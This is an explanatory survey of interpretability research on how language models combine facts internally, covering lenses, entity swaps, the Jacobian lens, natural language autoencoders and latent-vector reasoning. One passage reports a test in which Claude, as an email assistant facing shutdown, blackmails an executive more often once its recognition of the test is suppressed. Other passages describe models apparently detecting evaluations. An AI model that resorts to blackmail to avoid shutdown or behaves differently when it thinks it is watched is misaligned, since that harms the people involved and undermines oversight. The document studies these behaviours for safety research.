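Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately on 45,595 questions of 52 types, using three sizes of Llama 2. For the first step, they measured the logit-lens probability of the middle entity's first token at the end of its description, then changed the description so that it no longer referred to that entity. In the Eiffel Tower question, this could mean replacing the tower with the Colosseum and checking whether "France" becomes less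 likely.

At the best layer, the original description gave the higher probability in 71 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 78 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But "Eiffel Tower" might make "France" more likely whatever the question asks about it, so Yang and colleagues also ran a test that kept the subject and changed the relation. The original description then gave the higher probability in 63 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 76 per cent for the largest.

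For the second step, they shifted the hidden state in the direction that most increased the middle entity's probability. If the model uses France to find the capital, its output should become more like its output for "The capital of France is". This happened in 64 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 61 per cent for the largest, so the second step did not improve with size. The test measures only the direction of the change, so even a tiny change counts as a success.

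Both tests succeeded together in at most 46 per cent of cases for the smallest model when the subject changed. Yang and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25 per cent and call the evidence moderate. A stricter baseline is the rate expected if the two tests succeeded independently, which is about 45 per cent (0.71 × 0.64). This baseline is approximate because the peaks come from slightly different layers, but the averages give little sign that models use the middle entity more when they recall it. Results were much stronger for some types of question, such as those asking for the president of the country with a given national anthem.

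### Hopping too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated when each step finishes. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose middle entity is John Lennon and whose answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they compared questions where the model answered both the full question and its first step correctly with questions where it answered each step correctly on its own but got the full question wrong.

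They used Patchscopes to look for the middle entity at the end of its description and for the right answer at the last position. The table gives the percentage of questions in which they found each one, followed by the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model | Full question | Middle entity | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | right | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| | wrong | 48%, layer 7.4 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
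| Llama 3 8B | right | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| | wrong | 46%, layer 11.9 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | right | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| | wrong | 57%, layer 29.2 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | right | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| | wrong | 78%, layer 4.9 | 65%, layer 13.6 |

In every row the middle entity appears before the answer, as we would expect if the model reasons in two steps. But in three of these four models, it is decodable about as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. Finding France at "stands" would therefore help little in predicting whether the model answers "Paris".

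Biran and colleagues suggest that many errors occur because the first step finishes too late. Llama 3 8B fits this explanation best, since the middle entity appears three layers later when the model answers incorrectly. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, it appears slightly earlier when the answer is incorrect.

They tested the explanation by back-patching. For the Eiffel Tower question, this would mean saving the hidden state at "stands" after a late layer, running the question again, and inserting the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. The information then passes through the middle layers a second time. Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position.

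That figure counts a question as corrected if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and recognising a pair that works requires knowing the right answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions. The figure would be stronger evidence for their explanation if it were compared with the success rate of an equal number of arbitrary changes to the same hidden states.

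Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tried a related fix on Vicuna 13B. They processed the description of the middle entity separately and inserted the resulting hidden state while the model processed the rest of the question. Accuracy on 46 questions rose from 19.57 to 50 per cent, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers worked. Asking the model to think step by step gave 35.71 per cent, but a 20-token limit left little room for intermediate steps.

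Running the same layers repeatedly also gives the second step access to early layers. In such looped models, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the hidden states behind the second step closely resembled those for the same fact asked on its own. Ordinary models have to store facts in more than one place. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) traced GPT-2 Large's answers to two-step questions mainly to MLPs in layers 0 to 10, MLPs around layers 17 to 22, and both attention and MLPs in layers 29 to 35. This would fit two rounds of looking up facts, but the scores don't identify which fact each layer supplied.

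### When the answer appears before the middle entity

Longer questions complicate this picture. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that combine two, three or four facts, using GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B. They analysed questions for which the model got both the full question and each individual fact right.

If each step waits for the one before, the first middle entity should become decodable at the subject ("Tower" in the example) before the final answer does at the last position. These are the average layers at which each first appeared:

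| Facts combined | Llama 3: first middle entity | Llama 3: answer | GPT-J: first middle entity | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| Three | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| Four | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On questions that require four facts, Llama 3's answer becomes decodable at an earlier layer, on average, than the first middle entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. Among individual Llama 3 questions where both could be decoded, the answer came first in 37.2 per cent of those with two facts, 46.0 per cent with three and 69.8 per cent with four. In GPT-J, the averages for the answer and the first middle entity never cross.

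Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction. The shallow layers recall many associated entities at once, including some that belong to later steps, and attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible routes to it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question).

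Suppose the route through France has a weight of 0.6 and leads to "Paris" with probability 0.9, while a direct association with the Eiffel Tower has a weight of 0.4 and leads to "Paris" with probability 0.8. The model then answers "Paris" with probability 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86. Under this account, the clear order in two-step questions reflects the most probable route, and an early trace of the answer at the last position can influence the final choice, as an intuition would.

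To test that influence, they ran the model with noise added to the subject, then copied single activations from that run into an undisturbed one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing shallow-layer activations at the last few positions lowered the probability more than replacing activations at the subject's position, especially in longer questions. In Llama 3, replacing those shallow-layer activations had a much smaller effect.

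Llama 3 is the model whose average order reverses, yet its early states at the last positions matter less, so an answer that is decodable there at layer 4 may be a by-product that the model hardly uses. The noise also disturbs everything that depends on the subject, so even GPT-J's result doesn't show that the early answer, rather than other information at those positions, caused the effect.

### What the order of decoding can show

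The order of layers does limit which earlier results a model can use. The hidden state at "is" after layer 4 can use information from other positions only if layers before layer 4 produced it. If France truly first appeared at layer 6, the model could not have used it to produce a trace of Paris at layer 4.

However, Patchscopes shows only when it first detected France. France might already have been present at layer 2 in a form that the second prompt can't bring out, or at a position nobody examined, such as "country". An inversion is therefore weaker evidence against a strict sequence the more often the decoder misses entities. For most of their models, Biran and colleagues found the middle entity in only about half of the correctly answered questions.

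Decoding can also produce false positives. Liu and colleagues warn that states from shallow layers can produce random text that happens to contain common names, such as those of countries and cities. If the texts from each layer had a one in five chance of containing a common answer by accident, that answer would first appear at the fifth layer on average, close to the 4.24 for Llama 3. The rise in inversions from two facts to four would then need a separate explanation, such as longer questions more often having common names as answers.

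To reduce this noise, they kept only the 10 per cent of generated texts that most resembled the question. The inversion with four facts remained, but it shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they filtered across the whole dataset and to 0.78 when they filtered within each question. Counting how often an equally common wrong answer appears at the same layers would also help.

Decoding the middle entity before the answer is also weak evidence of two-step reasoning. A model might link the Eiffel Tower directly to both France and Paris, and retrieve France first. A decoder would then find France before Paris, as it would in a two-step calculation, even though deleting the representation of France would leave the answer unchanged.

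### Questions without a direct route

Researchers can try to exclude such direct associations when they choose the questions. Biran and colleagues tested the model on each question with part of it removed. For the Eiffel Tower question, the shortened prompts would be "The capital of the country is" and "The capital of the Eiffel Tower is". If the model completes either one with "Paris", the question is excluded. This test catches popular guesses and strong associations, but it could miss a direct association that depends on the full wording.

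In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) went further and checked whether the subject and answer appeared in the same document. They searched 4.8 billion public documents as a substitute for training data, which most companies keep private, and discarded every question whose subject and answer ever appeared together. They also removed answers that a model could guess from an incomplete question. The search for shared documents matters because such overlap was common in an earlier dataset. Subject and answer appeared together in one public collection of texts for 85 per cent of its questions, and for all of its questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

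The filtered set, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions. Yang and colleagues scored each of 41 models only on the questions for which it got both single facts right. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 84.5 per cent correctly when the middle entity was a country, but only 5.7 per cent when it was a year, as in "the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born". Its overall score was 7.6 per cent, mainly because the middle entity is a year in 6,975 of the questions and a country in only 166. When GPT-4o could write out the steps, it scored 92.8 per cent. On a comparable set without these precautions, models scored about three times as high as on SOCRATES.

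The high score for countries suggests that models can combine facts without a direct association, although it rests on few questions. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, they also decoded countries more often than years, which matches the difference in accuracy. But countries may be easier to decode than years. Pan and colleagues' survey cites this work as showing that models bypass the middle entity entirely on questions with shortcuts, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of countries with years can support.

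For one model, OLMo 7B, the training data is public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that a question's subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. They found 110 suitable questions for which the model got both single facts right at some point in training. The model answered 13 of these two-step questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. This is some of the best evidence that a model can combine facts it learned separately, but that a model of this size seldom does.

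Even so, knowing that a question has no direct association doesn't show which hidden state carried the middle entity. If there is a direct association, the model still may not have relied on it.

### Replacing the middle entity

The most direct test is to replace the representation of France in the model's hidden state with that of another country. If substituting Japan changes the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the model uses that representation to find the capital. If the answer stays "Paris", the representation may be present but unused, or the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

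Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied questions that go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons that represent the state, which the question doesn't name, and changing these neurons changed the model's output. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar result for models that also process images. In 40 questions about the capitals of countries shown by their flags, replacing the part of the hidden state that represented the country could redirect the final answer. Replacing the capital's representation as well gave better control, as expected if some information about the capital doesn't depend on the altered country.

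*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports the most detailed test, which uses further training to change facts a model has learned. Suppose the training teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model can state the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the old country's. On 213 questions of this kind, three models answered only about 30 per cent correctly after ordinary training on the new fact.

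The new facts are deliberately false and come from MQuAKE, an existing test set. Because they are false, the original training data is unlikely to have linked the person to Japan's head of state, so a correct answer probably doesn't come from a direct association between the two.

Shi took the hidden state for "Japan" from the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the description of the person's country ends. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy to about 55 per cent, from between 21 and 28 per cent depending on how Shi had trained in the new fact. Inserting the hidden state for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20 per cent, so the improvement didn't come from simply disturbing the model. In models that Shi had trained to represent the new country at that position, putting the old one back lowered accuracy from just over 50 per cent to between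 12 and 31 per cent.

The model computed the inserted state from a sentence that didn't mention heads of state. The state could still have carried the answer along with the country, as a late patch on the cards in the first section might carry the verdict "yes". But even if it held many facts about Japan, the model had to select the one the question asked for, so at least that part of the second step happened after the insertion.

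The layer also mattered in a related test on unedited facts in Qwen2.5-7B, where inserting the middle entity worked in layers 2 to 10 but failed in late layers. Blocking attention to that position from layer 24 of 28 onwards preserved at least 90 per cent of the correct answers, so by then the model had mostly finished using the entity. A decoder that finds France only at layer 26 would find it too late to explain the answer.

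Shi also compared the hidden state at layer 24 with the old and new countries. Ordinary training on the new fact raised the share of questions in which the state was closer to the new country from 23 per cent to only 38 per cent. The model could output "Japan" when asked for the country directly, but the state it used for the next step usually still resembled the old country.

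## Translating a language model's internal states into words

Shi could tell that a hidden state still resembled the old country because there were only two countries to compare it with. A researcher who doesn't know what a model may have inferred needs a method that turns the hidden state into words. The logit lens does this, but it can miss information that a middle layer stores in a different form from the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and tests it on Anthropic's Claude models.

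### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a hidden state disposes the model to write it, either next or later in the text. Building the lens for layer ℓ takes three steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
2. At each position t, calculate how a tiny change in the hidden state after layer ℓ would change the final hidden state, both at that position and at every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the final state's ith number per unit of change in the earlier state's jth number.
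3. Average these matrices over all positions and passages.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t,

where E stands for the average. To read any hidden state h from that layer, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and then proceeds as with the logit lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the output matrix W scored "nine" by the first and "cat" by the second. Suppose also that layer ℓ used them the other way round, so that increasing the second number made the model more likely to write "nine" later. J_ℓ would then swap the two numbers. For the hidden state (0, 1), the logit lens would give "cat" and the J-lens would give "nine".

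The averaging matters because a concept's effect in a single passage depends on how that passage uses it. Strengthening "France" in the hidden state makes "Paris" more likely in a question about a country's capital, and "French" more likely in a question about its language. Each of these effects occurs in only some contexts, but the model becomes more likely to mention France in many contexts, so the average should mostly link the representation of France to the country's name.

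The formula measures effects on the final layer, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the layer before it. Including the final layer sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readout, perhaps because that layer mostly adjusts the prediction of the next token. The choice of layer made only a small difference in their tests, but it mattered far more in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studied two models that run the same layers repeatedly. In that study, a lens aimed at the final state failed, so the researchers had to use nearer targets.

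### Reading "nine" and then "seven"

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They applied the J-lens at "ook", one of the tokens that make up "crookedly". From earlier to later layers, the readout included:

1. "arithmetic" and "math"
2. "nine", which is 3²
3. "seven", the answer
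4. "edly", the token that completes "crookedly"

Only the last of these is related to the sentence, so the others can't be predictions of the next token. The instruction to calculate may not be why they appeared, because in related tests, just mentioning a concept sometimes brought it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it.

A longer arithmetic problem gives better evidence that the order of the words in the readout follows the order of the calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. With layers numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last), the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readout at around layer 71, the next result, 42, about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching, which doesn't use the lens, showed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

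### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the hidden state. Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction that raises its score in the readout. If a hidden state contains 5 units of the vector for "soccer" and 1 unit of the vector for "rugby", the swap leaves 1 unit of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby". In general,

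h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where the columns of V are the two vectors, c holds the two amounts and σ exchanges them. Everything else in the hidden state stays the same.

In the first test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. When it was about to answer "Soccer", swapping in "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 88 per cent of trials after the swap, although none had been in the top ten before.

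This result follows partly from the method, because the lens is designed to find directions that make the model say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also represented each concept without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a readable part, which was the best approximation they could build from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The readable part held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

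These percentages compare changes of equal size. Variance depends on squared length, so a part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length. Making the two parts equal in length therefore enlarges the readable part nearly four times relative to the remainder. The test shows that the readable directions influence the answer much more than the remainder does for a change of the same size, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its original length.

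### Swapping a step in the reasoning

Changing an unstated step in the model's reasoning is a stronger test, because the model never outputs the word being changed. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the readout of its middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the answer that fits the new word the most probable one in 54 per cent of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

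The vector for "spider" might contain some of the answer, 8, so swapping it could change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers at different depths. Swapping the middle entity took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if the model uses the entity to find the answer.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, considers the related possibility that a model combines a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. The reviewer thinks Anthropic's results make this unlikely, but found that the two swaps were about equally effective on some questions in a replication with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

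Gurnee and colleagues also split the representations of middle entities in 90 two-step questions. They averaged the hidden states over several prompts that implied the same entity and used 25 J-lens vectors for the readable part. This part held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps in each experiment. A swap counts as successful if the named item ranks in the top five or, for two-step questions, if the answer ranks first.

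| What they swapped | Named item | Two-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88 | 60 |
| Readable part | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the readable part held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The remainder matters more in two-step questions than in naming an item. Gurnee and colleagues think it works by causing later layers to write the new entity into the readable part, since its success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent when they prevented this by holding the readable part fixed. But doing so also keeps the original entity there at full strength. The 6 per cent rate so obtained shows which part prevails when the two conflict, and the remainder could still have some influence of its own.

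Other swaps worked less often. One test applied the same swap to different questions, so replacing France with China should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps between countries worked best. Swaps between number words worked poorly, and those words were only weakly present in the readout. Small numbers may be represented mainly elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about "nine" and "seven" in the 3² − 2 example.

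Gurnee and colleagues removed the readable content by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was likely to write next. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

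### Properties the model uses without naming them

A model can use a property that never appears in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word. The model chose a word in the right tense, but "past" was not among the readout's top ten words at any point in the passage. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared as it read the same passage.

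Line lengths gave a similar result, and an intervention supported it. When the model continued a text with lines of about equal length, it broke its line at roughly the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the model had information about line length in both cases, but it used the form that the lens can read only when asked directly.

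A word in the readout can also be correct, and the model can use it for some questions, without it playing any role in the current output. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. When the question asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

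Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the readable part for reports and flexible reasoning, while routine processing bypasses it. They compare the readable part to the "global workspace" from one theory of consciousness, a limited store that many processes in the brain can access. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use the readable part. Someone tracing a model's reasoning therefore can't conclude much from a missing word until an intervention has shown that the task depends on that part.

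### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens also multiplies hidden states by a separate matrix for each layer, and adds a constant vector. But researchers choose the matrix differently, by training it to make each layer's readout match the model's final prediction. The trained matrix therefore uses whatever information in the hidden state helps predict that output.

On a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 of 100 onwards. "Mars" appeared in some of its rankings, but below words the model might be about to write. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but mostly fragments such as "vah" before layer 58.

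*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* attributes the difference between the tuned lens and the J-lens to what each one estimates. The tuned lens relies on correlation, so if texts that mention Mars often go on to mention red, it can learn to turn Mars into "red" before the model has worked out the colour. The J-lens estimates what the model would become more likely to say if Mars were very slightly stronger in the hidden state. A change that small shouldn't trigger the further steps that a full thought about Mars would, so the readout should stay closer to what the hidden state contains now.

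Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, such as the correct spelling of a mistyped word or the planned rhyme in a poem. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably in every set, although its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions. The tuned lens predicted the next token best at every layer, and the J-lens predicted it worst.

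That last result is relevant to *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of a small, older model. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the correct next token, which is not what the J-lens is for. The test doesn't show whether the J-lens can find intermediate steps in GPT-2, or whether a model that small has many.

### Single words and noisy early layers

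Since the J-lens has one vector per token, it has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes an extension that ranks a list of phrases, such as "ice cream", instead. The output is still a list without grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that the model has worked out how many legs a spider has, or only that three related concepts are active.

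In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* shows that the lens is at least partly responsible. Calculating the Jacobian means working backwards from the final layer, and errors accumulate on the way. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some quantities as constants, such as the divisor that rescales each hidden state.

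For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens didn't find it until layer 14. "Japan" could appear that early merely because it is associated with sushi. But on 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate entities lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested, so the R-lens directions seem closer to what the models use. In the smallest models, the R-lens was no better than the J-lens at finding concepts.

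Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address another source of noise: some positions in the text produce erratic Jacobians that distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar hidden states, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the erratic ones. It also uses the R-lens calculation. In preliminary tests, they found intermediate concepts more reliably with J++ than with either earlier lens.

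### What outside tests found

How much the J-lens improves on the logit lens depends on the test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that the language model Minerva-7B represented internally but suppressed in its answers. In the layers where the J-lens works best, the J-lens found such words in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21. The paper concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading hidden states than for changing them.

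The reviewer of the Anthropic paper expects the same, because errors in a J-lens vector do more damage in an intervention. Deleting an inaccurate vector leaves part of the concept in place, and adding one also adds its errors. The reviewer recommends using the lens to form hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but considers it less useful for confirming them until there is more data on false positives.

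Interventions are especially hard to interpret when the model then writes a long text. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. Removing the directions for 28 such words and word fragments cut the share of responses that called the scenario a test from 71 to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

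Gurnee and colleagues infer that recognising the test helped keep the model from resorting to blackmail. The reviewer points out that the deletion may only stop the model from writing words like "test", which would change the rest of its written reasoning. The spider question avoids this problem because the model answers in its next token.

The text used to build a lens can also affect its readout. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that lenses built from English and from Chinese text gave words in different languages for the same hidden state. This weakens the common inference that a model "thinks in English" because English words appear in its middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for that claim, since swapping English "big" for "long" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to a question in Chinese from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). But the vectors for a word and its translation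 may overlap, so the swap could have altered the Chinese word too.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the J-lens mathematically as an average over what the model is expected to output later. On this view, a word can rank highly because the model is likely to say it soon, whether or not it is a step towards the current answer. The readout alone can't show which words are steps, which is why the swaps matter.

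### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces a written description of a hidden state instead of a list of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the hidden state.

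If h is the hidden state, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt version, training minimises

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²].

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

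Training from plain copies of the model was unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

A description can score highly and still be false, because the two models learn together. The networks in the digit tasks could likewise label a 0 as "5" and still redraw it correctly. If the verbalizer always wrote "rabbit" for a plan to rhyme with "mouse", the reconstructor could learn to translate it back. The objective doesn't rule out such codes, but starting from summaries makes them less likely, as does a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

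The score also treats all variance alike. In the J-lens experiments, a part that accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept's variance had most of the influence on the model's output. Those experiments measured something different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a description could in principle explain 70 per cent of the variance and leave out the part that determines the answer.

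### Evidence for the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The model's own second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into hidden states, and the researchers added the difference, Δ, to the model's actual hidden state:

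h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough change, one new ending was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Its successes show that the description captured something that influences the rhyme. They are weaker evidence that the model had already planned "rabbit", because adding a strong enough "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. The test also doesn't check the rest of the description, since Δ contains only what the edit changed.

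A second case led to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a Russian reply, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote in it.

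This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original language. The discovery confirms that the descriptions contained real information about the coming reply, but it doesn't confirm their account of the user. A model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise translated prompts and answer in the original language without forming any belief about who wrote them.

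### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The description of the carrot couplet is right about the rhyme and the animal but wrong about much of the surrounding text. It refers to a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and quotes a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which is in the prompt.

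Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore rely on repeated themes rather than single statements. But the same verbalizer writes all the descriptions, so it could repeat the same error across them.

A claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked against the text, as a king's name can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims indirectly. They found that the descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real conversations, and less often after they rewrote an evaluation to be more realistic. This pattern would be expected if the descriptions reflected the model's suspicion, but also if the verbalizer detected signs of an artificial scenario in the hidden state and added the claim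 of suspicion itself.

Comparing the descriptions with J-lens readouts helps somewhat, because the J-lens does not use a second model, which could add a plausible story. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* counts the two methods' agreement about suspected tests as some support for both. It also notes that both rely on how the model's embedding space represents words, so they could share some errors.

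## Models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words

Many language models answer hard questions better if they write out their steps first, a practice called chain of thought. A reader can compare those written steps with what the lenses decode from the hidden states. Some experimental models instead carry hidden vectors from step to step and write only the answer, so a reader can see an intermediate value only by decoding it from the vectors.

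*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, an influential design of this kind. An ordinary language model converts its last hidden state into a token and takes that token as its next input. Coconut uses the hidden state itself as the next input for several steps, then writes its answer in words.

The model learns this in stages. Suppose Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The model first learns to write all three steps. Next, two hidden vectors replace the first step, and the model writes the other two. Each later stage replaces another step with two more vectors, until six vectors have replaced the whole solution. Training rewards a vector only for helping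 to predict the text that follows, so it need not represent the step it replaced.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason in hidden vectors. It solved 34.1 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 16.5 per cent when it answered immediately and 42.9 per cent when it wrote out its steps.

### CODI and its six vectors

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, closed most of that gap by having one network learn two tasks at once. As the "teacher", it writes out the steps and then the answer. As the "student", it produces six hidden vectors and then the answer. Training minimises

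L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_match,

where the first two terms penalise errors in each task's text and α, β and γ are weights. L_match is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's state there has taken in the written steps, so the student has to reach a similar state without them.

With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.1 per cent for a model that writes out its steps. Without L_match, CODI solved only 24.5 per cent. Shen and colleagues had to remove the last written step from the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it.

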